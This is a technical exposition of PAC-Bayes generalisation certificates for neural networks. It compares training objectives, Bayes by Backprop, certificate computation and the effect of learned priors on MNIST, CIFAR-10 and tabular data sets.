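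$$\mathrm{kl}(q\|p) \ge \frac{(p-q)^2}{2p}.$$

The two forms agree at $p = 1/4$, and the refined form is tighter when $p < 1/4$. Combining the refined form with the PAC-Bayes-kl bound gives $p - q \le \sqrt{2pc}$, where the unknown risk $p$ appears on both sides.

Rivasplata, Tankasali and Szepesvári solved this as a quadratic inequality in $\sqrt p$. Rearranging gives $p - \sqrt{2c}\,\sqrt p - q \le 0$, so $\sqrt p$ is at most the larger root, and squaring that root gives the *quadratic* objective:

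$$f_{\text{quad}} = \left(\sqrt{q + \frac c2} + \sqrt{\frac c2}\right)^2.$$

If the empirical risk is zero, this equals $2c$, about twice the exact inverse.

Thiemann, Igel and colleagues (2016), in *A Strongly Quasiconvex PAC-Bayesian Bound*, removed the square root another way. For any $\lambda > 0$, $\sqrt{ab} \le \frac12(\lambda a + b/\lambda)$. With $a = p$ and $b = 2c$, this turns the inequality into $p - q \le \lambda p/2 + c/\lambda$. Solving for $p$ gives the *lambda* objective, for $\lambda$ between 0 and 2:

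$$f_{\text{lambda}} = \frac{q}{1-\lambda/2} + \frac{c}{\lambda(1-\lambda/2)}.$$

This bound holds for all values of $\lambda$ at once, because the step that introduces $\lambda$ involves no probability. The user can therefore tune $\lambda$ on the data without a union bound. For given $q$ and $c$ the best value is

$$\lambda = \frac{2}{\sqrt{2q/c+1}+1},$$

and substituting it gives exactly the quadratic bound. The two objectives therefore have the same minimum, and any difference between the networks they produce comes from the optimisation.

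Thiemann and colleagues alternated between optimizing the posterior with $\lambda$ fixed and optimizing $\lambda$ with the posterior fixed. The bound is convex in each separately but not in both jointly, so it falls at every step but may converge to a local minimum. They applied the method to weighted collections of support vector machines, for which the best posterior has a closed form. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) presents the same scheme, and *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies* (2025) adapts it to reinforcement learning. The best Gaussian posterior for a network has no closed form, so Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues started from $\lambda = 1$ and updated both the posterior and $\lambda$ by gradient descent.

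A hypothetical example shows how the objectives differ. The empirical risk is 0.02 and the KL term is 30, with 30,000 examples and $\delta = 0.025$. The logarithm is 9.54, so $c = 39.54/30{,}000 \approx 0.00132$. A KL term of 30 is small because, in a network with 800,000 weights, it allows the typical weight to move by less than 1% of $\sigma_0$.

| Bound | Value | Weight on KL$/n$ relative to empirical risk |
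|---|---|---|
| Exact kl inversion | 0.028 | 2.9 |
| Quadratic, or lambda with the best $\lambda$ (0.30) | 0.029 | 3.3 |
| Lambda with $\lambda = 1$ | 0.043 | 1.0 |
| Classic | 0.046 | 9.7 |

The last column matters more for training than the values. As García-Pérez and colleagues point out, gradient descent follows a weighted sum of the gradients of $q$ and $c$, so a better approximation helps only if it brings the ratio of the two weights closer to that of the exact bound. In this case the classic objective gives the KL term more than three times the relative weight it has in the exact bound, which keeps the posterior too close to the prior. The quadratic objective's ratio is only slightly off. García-Pérez and colleagues also differentiated the exact inverse directly, which needs no closed formula, and proposed newer closed-form bounds.

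### Bayes by Backprop

PBB took its optimisation technique from *Bayes by Backprop*, which Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015), in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, developed for a Bayesian purpose. They wanted the Gaussian distribution over weights that is closest, in KL divergence, to the true Bayesian posterior. Up to a constant, that divergence equals the expected negative log-likelihood of the data plus the KL divergence from the prior. Dividing by $n$ gives

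$$f_{\text{bbb}} = q + \eta\,\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|Q^0)}{n}$$

with $\eta = 1$, where $q$ is now the average cross-entropy loss.

For a fixed $\lambda$, minimising the lambda objective is the same as minimising $f_{\text{bbb}}$ with $\eta = 1/\lambda$, provided both use the same loss. Since $\lambda$ must be below 2, this covers only values of $\eta$ above one half. A smaller $\eta$ lets the posterior fit the data more closely, but the objective then no longer corresponds to one of these bounds. The user can still compute a certificate afterwards, with the KL term at full weight. When Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues used the certificate to choose $\eta$ from a grid running from 0.00001 to 0.1, they always chose 0.1, the largest value.

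Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues attribute the adjustable $\eta$ to the 2015 paper and call it a "KL attenuating trick". Blundell and colleagues' method uses a different re-weighting, which puts slightly more than half of the KL term on the first batch of each pass, half as much on the next, and so on. The weights add up to one, so a full pass still includes the whole KL term.

García-Pérez and colleagues showed that tuning the factor $\eta$ can make up for a poor objective. A posterior that minimises one objective is a stationary point of another for some value of $\eta$. This agrees with their MNIST experiments, where tuning $\eta$ brought all three objectives to the same certificate. The best $\eta$ can be above 1. A well-chosen PAC-Bayes objective mainly saves the user from having to tune $\eta$.

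Blundell and colleagues also tried to learn the prior by gradient descent on the training objective, but the results got worse. A prior with few parameters adapts faster than the posterior, so it fits the poor initial weights, and the objective then penalizes the posterior for moving away from them. PBB avoids this by fixing the prior before it trains the posterior, which the bound also requires.

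### The gradient step

The empirical risk in the objective is an average over random weights, and training changes the distribution of those weights. Blundell and colleagues handled this by separating the randomness from the parameters. Each step draws a vector $V$ of independent standard Gaussian numbers and sets

$$w_i = \mu_i + \sigma_i V_i, \qquad \sigma_i = \log(1+e^{\rho_i}).$$

The second formula keeps the standard deviation positive while $\rho_i$ can take any value. If $f$ is the objective evaluated at these weights, the chain rule gives the two gradients

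$$\nabla_{\mu_i} f = \frac{\partial f}{\partial w_i} + \frac{\partial f}{\partial \mu_i}, \qquad \nabla_{\rho_i} f = \frac{\partial f}{\partial w_i}\cdot\frac{V_i}{1+e^{-\rho_i}} + \frac{\partial f}{\partial \rho_i}.$$

Both gradients use the derivative with respect to $w_i$, which ordinary backpropagation computes. The remaining terms come from the KL divergence, which has an exact formula for Gaussians. A step therefore takes at most about twice as much computation as in ordinary training, and the number of parameters doubles.

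The formulas also show how training adjusts the noise levels. If pushing a weight away from its mean tends to raise the loss, then $\partial f/\partial w_i$ and $V_i$ tend to have the same sign, and gradient descent reduces $\sigma_i$. The KL term pulls $\sigma_i$ back towards $\sigma_0$ and $\mu_i$ back towards $\mu_i^0$. At the first step the posterior equals the prior, so both pulls are zero and only the data determine the direction of the update.

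For the classic and lambda objectives, a single draw of $V$ gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient, because both objectives are linear in the empirical risk. The quadratic objective has the empirical risk under a square root, so its estimate is slightly biased. The bias can change the posterior that training finds, but it doesn't affect the validity of the certificate.

### Why training uses a different loss

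Gradient descent on the error rate fails, because a tiny change in the weights usually changes no prediction and the gradient is then zero. The standard substitute is the cross-entropy loss, $-\log\pi_y$, where $\pi_y$ is the probability the network gives to the correct label. This loss has no upper limit, whereas the PAC-Bayes-kl bound needs a loss between 0 and 1. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues therefore replaced probabilities below a floor $p_{\min}$ with the floor itself, as Dziugaite and Roy had done in 2018, and rescaled:

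$$\ell = \frac{-\log\max(\pi_y,\,p_{\min})}{\log(1/p_{\min})}.$$

A floor of $p_{\min} = 10^{-5}$, which gives a divisor of about 11.5, worked well. Floors above 0.01 distorted the loss and made training worse.

A certificate for this *surrogate loss* gives only a weak bound on the error rate. A wrong prediction with $\pi_y = 0.4$ has a surrogate loss of only 0.08. The network can predict a wrong label only if $\pi_y$ is at most one half, so every error has a surrogate loss of at least $\log 2/11.5 \approx 0.06$. The error rate can therefore be up to 16.6 times the surrogate risk, and a surrogate certificate of 0.015 would guarantee only an error rate below 0.25. For this reason, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues computed a separate certificate for the error rate after training.

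Dividing the cross-entropy by 11.5 also has the same effect on training as multiplying the KL term by 11.5. With $\lambda = 1$, the lambda objective therefore penalises distance from the prior 11.5 times as heavily as Bayes by Backprop does with $\eta = 1$ and the usual loss. In 2025, García-Pérez and colleagues found that the error rate of their MNIST network was roughly proportional to the surrogate loss during training. They estimated the ratio as training progressed and scaled up the gradient of the loss to match. With a data-free prior, this lowered the quadratic objective's certificate from 0.425 to about 0.345.

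### Certifying the trained network

To estimate the posterior's average error on the certificate set, PBB uses random draws of the weights and an extra kl inversion, a method from Langford and Caruana. Draw $N$ weight vectors from the posterior and let $\hat q_N$ be their average error on the certificate set. With probability at least $1-\delta'$ over these draws, the true average $q$ satisfies

$$\mathrm{kl}(\hat q_N\|q) \le \frac{1}{N}\log\frac{2}{\delta'}.$$

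Inverting this gives an upper limit on $q$. The PAC-Bayes certificate rises with its empirical risk, so replacing $q$ with this upper limit keeps it valid. The result is one kl inversion inside another:

$$L(Q) \le \mathrm{kl}^{-1}\left(\mathrm{kl}^{-1}\left(\hat q_N\,\Big|\,\frac1N\log\frac{2}{\delta'}\right)\,\Big|\;\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|Q^0_{\text{pri}})+\log\frac{2\sqrt{n-m}}{\delta}}{n-m}\right).$$

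The inner inversion covers the error from sampling weights, and the outer one covers the error from having limited examples. Either can fail, so the certificate holds with probability at least $1-\delta-\delta'$. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues used the values from Dziugaite and Roy's 2017 experiments, $\delta = 0.025$, $\delta' = 0.01$ and $N = 150{,}000$ weight draws, for an overall confidence of 96.5%. García-Pérez and colleagues still used 150,000 draws in 2025.

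In the invented case, suppose that 0.02 is the average error over 150,000 draws and that the 30,000 examples are the certificate set. The inner right-hand side is $\log(200)/150{,}000 \approx 0.000035$, and the inner inversion raises the empirical error from 0.02 to 0.0212. The outer inversion, with $c = 0.00132$ as before, then gives a certificate of about 0.0295, compared with 0.028 without the sampling correction. With only 1,000 draws the certificate would be about 0.049, so the number of draws strongly affects the certificate when the error is small.

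Testing 150,000 networks on 30,000 images each takes 4.5 billion predictions. Langford and Caruana's original version needs far fewer because it pairs each draw of the weights with a single random example. The same inequality holds with $N$ equal to the number of pairs. Testing every network on all the images gives an average that fluctuates less, but this does not tighten the inequality.

### Choosing hyperparameters by certificate

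Researchers usually choose hyperparameters (the settings used in training) by comparing them on a validation set. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues did this for their ordinary networks, holding back 4% of the MNIST training data and 5% of CIFAR-10. For PBB, they chose the run with the lowest error certificate, so they did not need to hold back any data for validation.

Picking the best of $C$ candidates requires a union bound, which adds $\log C$ to the numerator of the outer right-hand side. The formula that Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues evaluated omits this term. They argued that with 30,000 certificate examples, a union bound over even 42 million combinations would make no significant difference.

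The listed settings allow 1,260 combinations, from seven values of $\sigma_0$, five dropout rates, and three learning rates and two momentum values for each of the two training stages. But the union bound only has to cover settings that change the prior, because the PAC-Bayes bound already holds for all posteriors at once. The posterior's learning rate and momentum therefore don't count, which leaves 210 different priors. In the invented example, adding $\log 210 \approx 5.3$ to the numerator raises the certificate from 0.0295 to 0.0301. With 42 million priors it would be 0.0313. Different architectures or random initial weights also count as different priors if the user selects among them.

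Selection also affects the limit $\delta'$ on the sampling error, because each candidate's certificate relies on its own random draws. The simplest solution is to draw 150,000 new weight vectors for the selected network and recompute its certificate.

A union bound can cover even an infinite list of priors. Langford and Caruana used this to choose the width of their prior. Dziugaite and Roy allowed prior variances of $0.1\,e^{-j/100}$ for every positive integer $j$ and gave the $j$-th value a share of $\delta$ proportional to $1/j^2$. They treated the variance as continuous during training and rounded it to an allowed value at the end. At a variance of $e^{-6}$, where their optimisation started, the union bound adds about 12 to the numerator, or 0.0002 after division by their 55,000 examples. With 300 certificate examples it would add 0.04, so a short list of candidates is better for small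 data sets.

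## How tight were the certificates on MNIST and CIFAR-10?

The tightest MNIST certificate that Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues published in 2021 was 0.0155, for a randomised network with a test error of 0.0104. Their tightest CIFAR-10 certificate was 0.1667, for a randomised network with a test error of 0.1475. Both networks had a learned prior. With data-free priors, every MNIST certificate in the paper was above 0.2.

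The method's first figures appeared in the 2019 preprint *PAC-Bayes with Backprop*, where Rivasplata, Tankasali and Szepesvári reported a test error of about 1.4% on MNIST and a bound of about 2.3%. That bound is hard to reconcile with the later results. The preprint used a data-free prior, and the 2021 paper's best certificate for such a prior is 21.65%, more than nine times as high.

### Networks, data and selection

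For MNIST, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues trained the fully connected network from the worked example, which has two hidden layers of 600 units. They also trained a small convolutional network, which applies the same filters across the whole image, with two convolutional and two fully connected layers. For CIFAR-10, they used convolutional networks with 9, 13 and 15 layers and about 6, 10 and 13 million weights, respectively.

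The learned prior was trained on half of MNIST's 60,000 training images, and on either 50% or 70% of CIFAR-10's 50,000, which left 25,000 or 15,000 CIFAR-10 images for the certificate. Every certificate has a stated confidence of 96.5%. For each network, prior and objective, the experiments searched a grid of settings and kept the run with the lowest error certificate. They left out batch normalisation, data augmentation and other standard aids to accuracy in order to test the objectives alone.

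The published tables have no error bars. With 10,000 test images, the standard error of a measured error rate is about 0.001 when the rate is 0.01, and about 0.004 when it is 0.15. Several of the differences below are no larger than these standard errors.

### MNIST results

The table gives the 2021 results for the quadratic objective. The KL column is the KL term divided by the number of examples, and the last column is the test error of the randomised predictor.

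| Network | Prior | KL term / n | Empirical error | Certificate | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | data-free | 0.1383 | 0.0951 | 0.3155 | 0.0921 |
| Fully connected | learned | 0.0010 | 0.0204 | 0.0279 | 0.0202 |
| Convolutional | data-free | 0.1039 | 0.0535 | 0.2165 | 0.0513 |
| Convolutional | learned | 0.0001 | 0.0127 | 0.0155 | 0.0104 |

Learning the prior cut the fully connected network's KL term from about 8,300 to at most 60, far more than the halving needed to make up for the smaller certificate set. The predictor also became more accurate, because it no longer had to stay close to random weights. The network at the prior's centre already had the same test error as the final predictor. The certificates fell from 3.4 and 4.2 times the test error to 1.4 and 1.5.

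Some of the printed certificates are lower than the bound allows, given the other values in the table. In the classic objective's row for the convolutional network with a learned prior, the empirical error is 0.0139 and the certificate is 0.0166, which implies that the right-hand side of the bound is about 0.00024. But with 30,000 certificate examples, the logarithmic term alone is 0.00032. Most of the learned-prior rows fit the formula if $n$ is the size of the full training set, but the theorem requires the size of the certificate set. The journal's page for Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues' paper showed no correction as of April 2026, and the discrepancy remains unexplained.

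The discrepancy is too small to change the overall conclusions. Using the certificate-set size in the formula raises 0.0279 to 0.029 or 0.032, depending on which of the two sizes the KL column uses as its denominator. It also raises 0.0155 to 0.016 or 0.017, and the best CIFAR-10 certificate from 0.1667 to 0.171 or 0.176. The rest of this section uses the printed figures.

For the convolutional network, the reported certificate is 0.0051 above the test error, and the PAC-Bayes bound accounts for only 0.0028 of that. About 0.0009 more is the allowance for estimating the empirical error from random draws of the weights. The empirical-error column seems to include this allowance. The remaining 0.0014 is the difference between the network's error on the certificate images and on the test images, which could easily be due to chance.

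In 2018, Dziugaite and Roy's private prior gave a bound of 0.21, at a test error of 0.12, for a network with the same architecture as the fully connected one here. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues credited the improvement to both the prior and the training objectives, but in their results the prior matters far more. Learning the prior lowered the fully connected network's certificate by about 0.3 under either objective. Replacing the classic objective with the quadratic one lowered it from 0.3304 to 0.3155 with a data-free prior, and from 0.0284 to 0.0279 with a learned one.

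Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues repeated the convolutional network experiments with Laplace distributions, which have heavier tails than Gaussians, and the certificates changed little. With a learned prior, the certificate was 0.0167 for the quadratic objective and 0.0155 for the classic objective. With Gaussians, these two values were nearly swapped.

### Accuracy against tightness

The objectives differ in how far they let the posterior move from the prior. The next table gives results for the fully connected MNIST network with a learned prior. In the last row, Bayes by Backprop multiplies the KL term by 0.1 during training, the value that gave its lowest certificate.

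| Objective | KL term / n | Certificate | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic | 0.0001 | 0.0284 | 0.0230 |
| Quadratic | 0.0010 | 0.0279 | 0.0202 |
| Lambda | 0.0054 | 0.0354 | 0.0196 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 0.0704 | 0.0968 | 0.0179 |

Test error fell as the posterior moved further from the prior, but the certificate got worse once the posterior moved further than it did under the quadratic objective. An ordinary network of the same architecture had a test error of 0.0152, lower than all four. The gap was smaller for the convolutional network, where test error was 0.0092 for the ordinary network and 0.0104 for the quadratic objective.

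Since the lambda and quadratic objectives have the same minimum, the difference between their results must come from the optimisation, which starts at $\lambda = 1$. At the quadratic solution in the table, the best $\lambda$ is about 0.4, which gives the KL term 2.5 times as much weight as the starting value. If $\lambda$ stayed too close to 1 during training, that would explain why the lambda posterior moved further, and it would also fit the data-free results, where the best $\lambda$ is about 0.9 and the two certificates are only 4% apart.

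Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues also tested the effect of shrinking the KL term. They trained the convolutional network with all four objectives and multiplied the KL term by a factor that the paper gives as 0.001 in one place and 0.0001 in another.

With a data-free prior, this lowered the quadratic objective's test error from 0.0513 to 0.0305 but raised its certificate from 0.2165 to 0.2824. With a learned prior, the test error fell only from 0.0104 to 0.0101, a difference of three images in 10,000, while the certificate almost doubled, from 0.0155 to 0.0296. The lambda objective's test error fell more, from 0.0106 to 0.0092, but its certificate rose from 0.0186 to 0.0354.

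As the posterior moved further from the prior, the empirical error for the quadratic objective with a learned prior fell from 0.0127 to 0.0087, much more than the test error did. The posterior also trains on the certificate images, and with almost no penalty it apparently began to fit them individually. The larger KL term in the certificate corrects for this.

### How long to train

In a separate experiment on the fully connected network, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues varied the number of passes through the data, up to 20 for each stage. Training both the prior and the posterior for longest gave the best test errors and certificates. When the prior was trained for only one or two passes, more posterior training made up much of the difference. A random prior was a serious handicap, and longer posterior training did not bring the results to the same level.

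Training the posterior for as many as 1,000 passes did not worsen the test error or the certificate. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues took this as support for Blundell and colleagues' finding that the KL term acts as a regulariser. In the convolutional network, the noise levels all started at 0.05, and training reduced them most in the input and output layers. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues suggested trying a different starting value for each layer.

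### CIFAR-10 results

CIFAR-10 is a harder test, since even the ordinary networks misclassified 14% to 19% of the test images. Each cell gives the certificate, with the randomised predictor's test error in brackets. All the priors are learned.

| Layers | Share of data for the prior | Classic | Quadratic | Lambda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 50% | 0.2901 (0.2537) | 0.3034 (0.2452) | 0.3730 (0.2307) |
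| 9 | 70% | 0.2377 (0.2161) | 0.2502 (0.2137) | 0.3128 (0.2081) |
| 13 | 50% | 0.2127 (0.1880) | 0.2256 (0.1809) | 0.2737 (0.1740) |
| 13 | 70% | 0.1758 (0.1588) | 0.1832 (0.1568) | 0.2177 (0.1541) |
| 15 | 50% | 0.1954 (0.1686) | 0.2174 (0.1668) | 0.2707 (0.1618) |
| 15 | 70% | 0.1667 (0.1475) | 0.1806 (0.1463) | 0.2121 (0.1437) |

On CIFAR-10, the best certificate is 1.13 times the test error. This ratio is smaller than on MNIST, but the absolute gap, 0.019, is larger. For comparison, the private priors that Lampert and colleagues tested in 2026 gave a certificate of 0.757 for a network with 13.2 million weights.

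Training the prior on 70% of the data instead of 50% lowered every certificate and every test error in the table, even though it left 10,000 fewer images for computing the certificate. Half of the data was evidently too little to train a good prior on this task. With 70%, the randomised predictors had test errors close to those of the ordinary networks, which were 0.1946, 0.1566 and 0.1413 for 9, 13 and 15 layers.

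The classic objective gave the tightest certificate in all six rows, although its bound is the loosest of the three at low risk. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues attributed this to the form of Pinsker's inequality used to derive that bound, which is tighter than the other form when the risk is above 0.25. That explanation is doubtful because training minimised the surrogate loss, which averaged less than 0.1 on the training data for both the classic and the quadratic objective.

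The classic objective's heavier weight on the KL term is a more likely cause. For the 15-layer network with 70% of the data in the prior set, switching from the quadratic to the classic objective raised the empirical error from 0.1513 to 0.1548. It also cut the KL term divided by $n$ from 0.0028 to 0.0003, which reduced the gap between empirical error and certificate from 0.029 to 0.012.

On the same network, Bayes by Backprop matched the ordinary network's test error of 0.1413, but its certificate was much higher, at 0.5572. For the 9-layer network with half of the data in the prior set, its certificate was 0.8633, only slightly below the 0.9 error rate of random guessing.

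These certificates cover only the randomised predictor. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues also measured the test error of the single network at the posterior mean, and of a majority vote among 100 networks drawn from the posterior. On CIFAR-10 all three predictors had similar test errors. On MNIST the randomised predictor did clearly worse than the others when the prior was data-free. With fully connected networks, its error was 0.0921, compared with 0.0558 for the posterior mean.

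### Depth and the KL term

On CIFAR-10, the KL term did not grow with the size of the network, even though it is a sum over weights. With half of the data in the prior set, the quadratic objective's KL term divided by $n$ was 0.0089 for 9 layers, 0.0042 for 13 and 0.0053 for 15. With 70%, the values were 0.0026, 0.0015 and 0.0028. For the lambda objective and Bayes by Backprop, the 15-layer network had a much smaller KL term than the 9-layer one at both splits.

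In the 15-layer network, a value of 0.0028 corresponds to a KL term of at most 140, spread over about 13 million weights. The typical weight therefore moved by less than half a percent of a prior standard deviation.

Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues suggested that training makes smaller updates, measured by total length, in a higher-dimensional weight space. But the deeper networks also had better priors, so there was less error to correct when training their posteriors. With half of the data, the test error at the prior's centre was 0.2518 for 9 layers and 0.1688 for 15. The search also chose the prior's standard deviation separately for each network, so this value, which directly scales the KL term, could differ between them. The experiments do not separate these explanations.

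A posterior that stays close to its prior is useful only if the prior is already good. García-Pérez and colleagues left learned priors out of their 2025 study because the posteriors hardly moved from the priors on CIFAR-10, which in their view made the method equivalent to an ordinary train-test split.

### Does a lower certificate mean a better network?

Choosing settings by certificate makes sense only if networks with lower certificates also make fewer errors. To check this, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues compared certificates with test errors for more than 600 runs of the convolutional MNIST network. All runs used the quadratic objective and a learned Gaussian prior, but differed in their grid-search settings. The researchers used the full test set but only 10% of the training images, to produce a wider range of accuracies.

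Test error rose clearly with the certificate, and it correlated more closely with the error certificate than with the surrogate-loss certificate. The points scattered more widely at high values, but the relationship was fairly stable among the best runs, where selection takes place. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues therefore used the error certificate to choose the settings in all their other experiments.

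The study covers one objective, and its result does not extend to comparisons between objectives. In all six rows of the CIFAR-10 table, the order of the three objectives by certificate is the exact reverse of their order by test error. Bayes by Backprop fits the same pattern, with the highest certificate and the lowest test error each time. Choosing the objective with the lowest certificate would therefore have given the least accurate of the four predictors in every case. The increase in test error over the best predictor would have been small for the 15-layer network with 70% of the data in the prior set (0.1475 against 0.1413) and larger for the 9-layer network with 50% (0.2537 against 0.2198).

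Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues called their methods "promising examples" of self-certified learning. They said that before claiming to have achieved it, they would need to test many more data sets and architectures, or have a theory of which problems give tight certificates. In a follow-up paper, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2021) extended the tests to six data sets and found consistently tight certificates with learned priors.

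## How much data should the prior get, and how should it be trained?

The best share of the data for the prior depends on how much the prior still improves with more examples and how many examples remain for the certificate. In the widest comparison so far, on six data sets in 2021, half the data was best on three, and a larger share was better on large data sets. The theory comes from *On the Role of Data in PAC-Bayes Bounds* (2021), in which Dziugaite, Hsu and colleagues asked whether someone who knew the data distribution would still have a reason to learn the prior from data.

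### The oracle prior

Dziugaite, Hsu and colleagues used a bound that is linear in the empirical risk and the KL term. For any $\beta$ between 0 and 1 fixed in advance, with probability at least $1-\delta$, for all $Q$,

$$L(Q) \le \frac{\hat L_S(Q)}{\beta} + \frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|Q^0)+\log\frac1\delta}{2\beta(1-\beta)\,n}.$$

Because the bound is linear, its average over samples depends on the prior only through the average KL term. The fixed prior that minimises this average is the expected posterior, $\mathbb{E}[Q_S]$, which Catoni also found to be best. Dziugaite, Hsu and colleagues call it the *oracle prior* because computing it requires knowing the data distribution. With this prior, the average KL term is the mutual information $I(w;S)$ between the weights and the sample.

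Now let the prior depend on a prior set $S_{\text{pri}}$ of $m$ examples. The best choice is then the *data-dependent oracle prior*, $\mathbb{E}[Q_S \mid S_{\text{pri}}]$, which averages only over the examples outside the prior set. Its average KL term is the conditional mutual information $I(w;S\mid S_{\text{pri}})$. This is never larger than $I(w;S)$, but the bound divides it by $n-m$ instead of $n$. The data-dependent oracle prior gives the tighter bound on average exactly when

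$$\frac{I(w;S)}{n} - \frac{I(w;S\mid S_{\text{pri}})}{n-m} > 2(1-\beta)B + \frac{m\log(1/\delta)}{n(n-m)}.$$

Here $B$ is the average amount by which the empirical risk on the certificate set exceeds its value on the full sample. It is zero if the prior set is a random subset. The last term is tiny unless the prior uses nearly all the data.

Mutual information obeys the chain rule $I(w;S) = I(w;S_{\text{pri}}) + I(w;S\mid S_{\text{pri}})$, so splitting the data can beat the oracle prior only if the prior examples influence the weights more, per example, than the remaining ones do. An algorithm that treats all examples alike, such as a support vector machine, can't meet this condition, because when examples are independent, the information each one adds never decreases as others become known. For such an algorithm the oracle prior is always at least as good as a split, and splitting is worthwhile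 only because nobody knows the oracle prior. Stochastic gradient descent can meet the condition because it processes the examples in order, and the early ones can matter more.

### An example where the prior needs data

Dziugaite, Hsu and colleagues constructed a case in which this difference determines whether the bound is vacuous. The 100 training examples have labels of $+1$ or $-1$. Part of each input always points in the direction of the label, and another 1,000 coordinates are pure noise. Training starts a linear classifier at zero weights and makes one pass through the data, adding $y_t x_t/t$ to the weights at step $t$, so the first example counts 100 times as much as the last. Gaussian noise added at the end makes the classifier random.

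The classifier is accurate, but its weights also contain the noise from the early examples. That noise differs from sample to sample, so no fixed prior can account for it. With the oracle prior, the average bound is at least about 1.1, which is vacuous. If the prior depends on the first 24 examples, the average bound is at most about 0.15.

Their formulas show that those 24 examples account for almost all of the KL term. Its average is 49.8 under the oracle prior and 1.0 once they are known. When the empirical risk is close to zero, the linear bound with the best $\beta$ is twice the sum of the KL term and $\log(1/\delta)$, divided by the number of certificate examples. With $\delta = 0.05$ this gives

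$$\frac{2(49.8+3.0)}{100} \approx 1.06 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{2(1.0+3.0)}{76} \approx 0.10.$$

(These figures assume a variance of 1 for the added noise. The paper prints 4, but that would give only about 0.32 for the oracle prior. A variance of 1 also makes 24 the best number of prior examples, as the paper reports, so the 4 is probably a misprint.)

The oracle prior's bound is vacuous partly because the linear bound is loose for large KL terms. With the same KL terms, the PAC-Bayes-kl bound is about 0.43 for the oracle prior and 0.09 for the split. The split still gives the tighter bound, but neither bound is vacuous.

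### Predicting the weights of a trained network

In their 2021 experiments, Dziugaite, Hsu and colleagues first left the training of the network unchanged. The posterior was a Gaussian centred on the weights that stochastic gradient descent found using all the data. For the prior, they ran gradient descent on only the first part of the data, with the same initial weights and the same order of examples, and centred a Gaussian on the result. If both Gaussians have the same fixed variance, the KL term per certificate example is proportional to

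$$\frac{\|w_S - w_{\text{pri}}\|^2}{n-m}.$$

The share of data that minimised this ratio was above 20% for a fully connected network on MNIST. For LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, it was between 0% and 10% on both MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing photographs. Smaller training batches increased the best share, probably because they make training more random.

To approximate the oracle priors, the researchers replaced the examples outside the prior set with fresh ones, called a *ghost sample*. This moved the prior closer to the final weights when the prior set was small. Once the prior set held 40% of the data, the ghost sample no longer helped, so a prior trained on the prior set alone was about as good as one that used extra knowledge of the distribution.

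The certificates themselves used no ghost sample. For all three combinations of network and data set, the tightest certificate came from a learned prior. The best one on MNIST was about 0.11. The best previously published bound was 0.46, which Wenda Zhou and colleagues obtained in 2019 by compressing the network. Certificates were looser when training continued to a lower training error, apparently because late training moves the weights in directions that the prior can't predict.

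The best share of data for the prior was much larger when the posterior was trained by minimising a PAC-Bayes bound, as in PBB. Certificates and test errors then fell until the prior had about 90% of the data. For the fully connected MNIST network with 600 units per hidden layer, a data-free prior gave a certificate of 0.303 and a test error of 0.116, while a prior learned from 70% of the data gave a certificate of 0.031 and a test error of 0.022. On CIFAR-10, a 20-layer network had a certificate of about 0.23 and a test error of about 0.20, compared with a test error of 0.16 for ordinary training.

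The difference between the two experiments makes sense because a posterior that minimises the bound stays close to the prior. The prior therefore has to be accurate itself, which takes more data than predicting the weights of an unchanged posterior, whose accuracy doesn't depend on the prior.

Dziugaite, Hsu and colleagues also tried to reproduce the certificate of 0.023 that the 2019 preprint *PAC-Bayes with Backprop* reported for a data-free prior, but they could not, even after corresponding with its authors. They obtained 0.303, which is close to the 0.3155 that Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues later published for the same architecture.

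### Certificates on six data sets

In *Learning PAC-Bayes Priors for Probabilistic Neural Networks*, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues varied the share of the training data used to learn the prior, testing small fully connected networks with the quadratic objective on MNIST and five tabular data sets. The table gives the 2021 certificates for each share, with the data-free prior at 0%.

| Data set | Training examples | 0% | 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% |
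|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bioresponse | 3,001 | 0.531 | 0.344 | 0.314 | 0.291 | 0.305 | 0.345 |
| Spambase | 3,681 | 0.485 | 0.213 | 0.197 | 0.127 | 0.144 | 0.182 |
| Har | 8,239 | 0.789 | 0.072 | 0.042 | 0.037 | 0.035 | 0.037 |
| Mammography | 8,946 | 0.038 | 0.024 | 0.024 | 0.023 | 0.027 | 0.031 |
| Electricity | 36,250 | 0.441 | 0.244 | 0.234 | 0.233 | – | 0.223 |
| MNIST | 60,000 | 0.321 | 0.082 | 0.047 | 0.030 | 0.028 | 0.026 |

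The table omits one Electricity value because the paper prints it as 0.028, the same as for MNIST. This must be a copying error, since the prior's test error was 0.208. Another table in the paper gives the Electricity certificate at 50% as 0.221. If that value is right, giving the prior a larger share of the data does not improve the Electricity certificate.

Giving the prior even 10% of the data made a large difference. On Har, the certificate fell from 0.789 to 0.072 with about 800 prior examples. Beyond 50%, the certificates for the two smallest data sets got clearly worse, while MNIST's continued to improve.

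The certificate rises on Spambase mostly because fewer examples remain to compute it. Training the prior on 50, 75 and 90% of the data leaves 1,840, 920 and 368 examples. If the error on those examples is 0.10 each time, roughly what the reported certificates imply, and the KL term is zero, the PAC-Bayes-kl bound gives certificates of 0.131, 0.144 and 0.170, close to the reported values. Halving the number of remaining examples widens the margin above the empirical error by about 40%. In this calculation, moving from 50 to 75% raises the certificate by 0.013, while the better prior lowered the test error by only 0.009, from 0.065 to 0.056.

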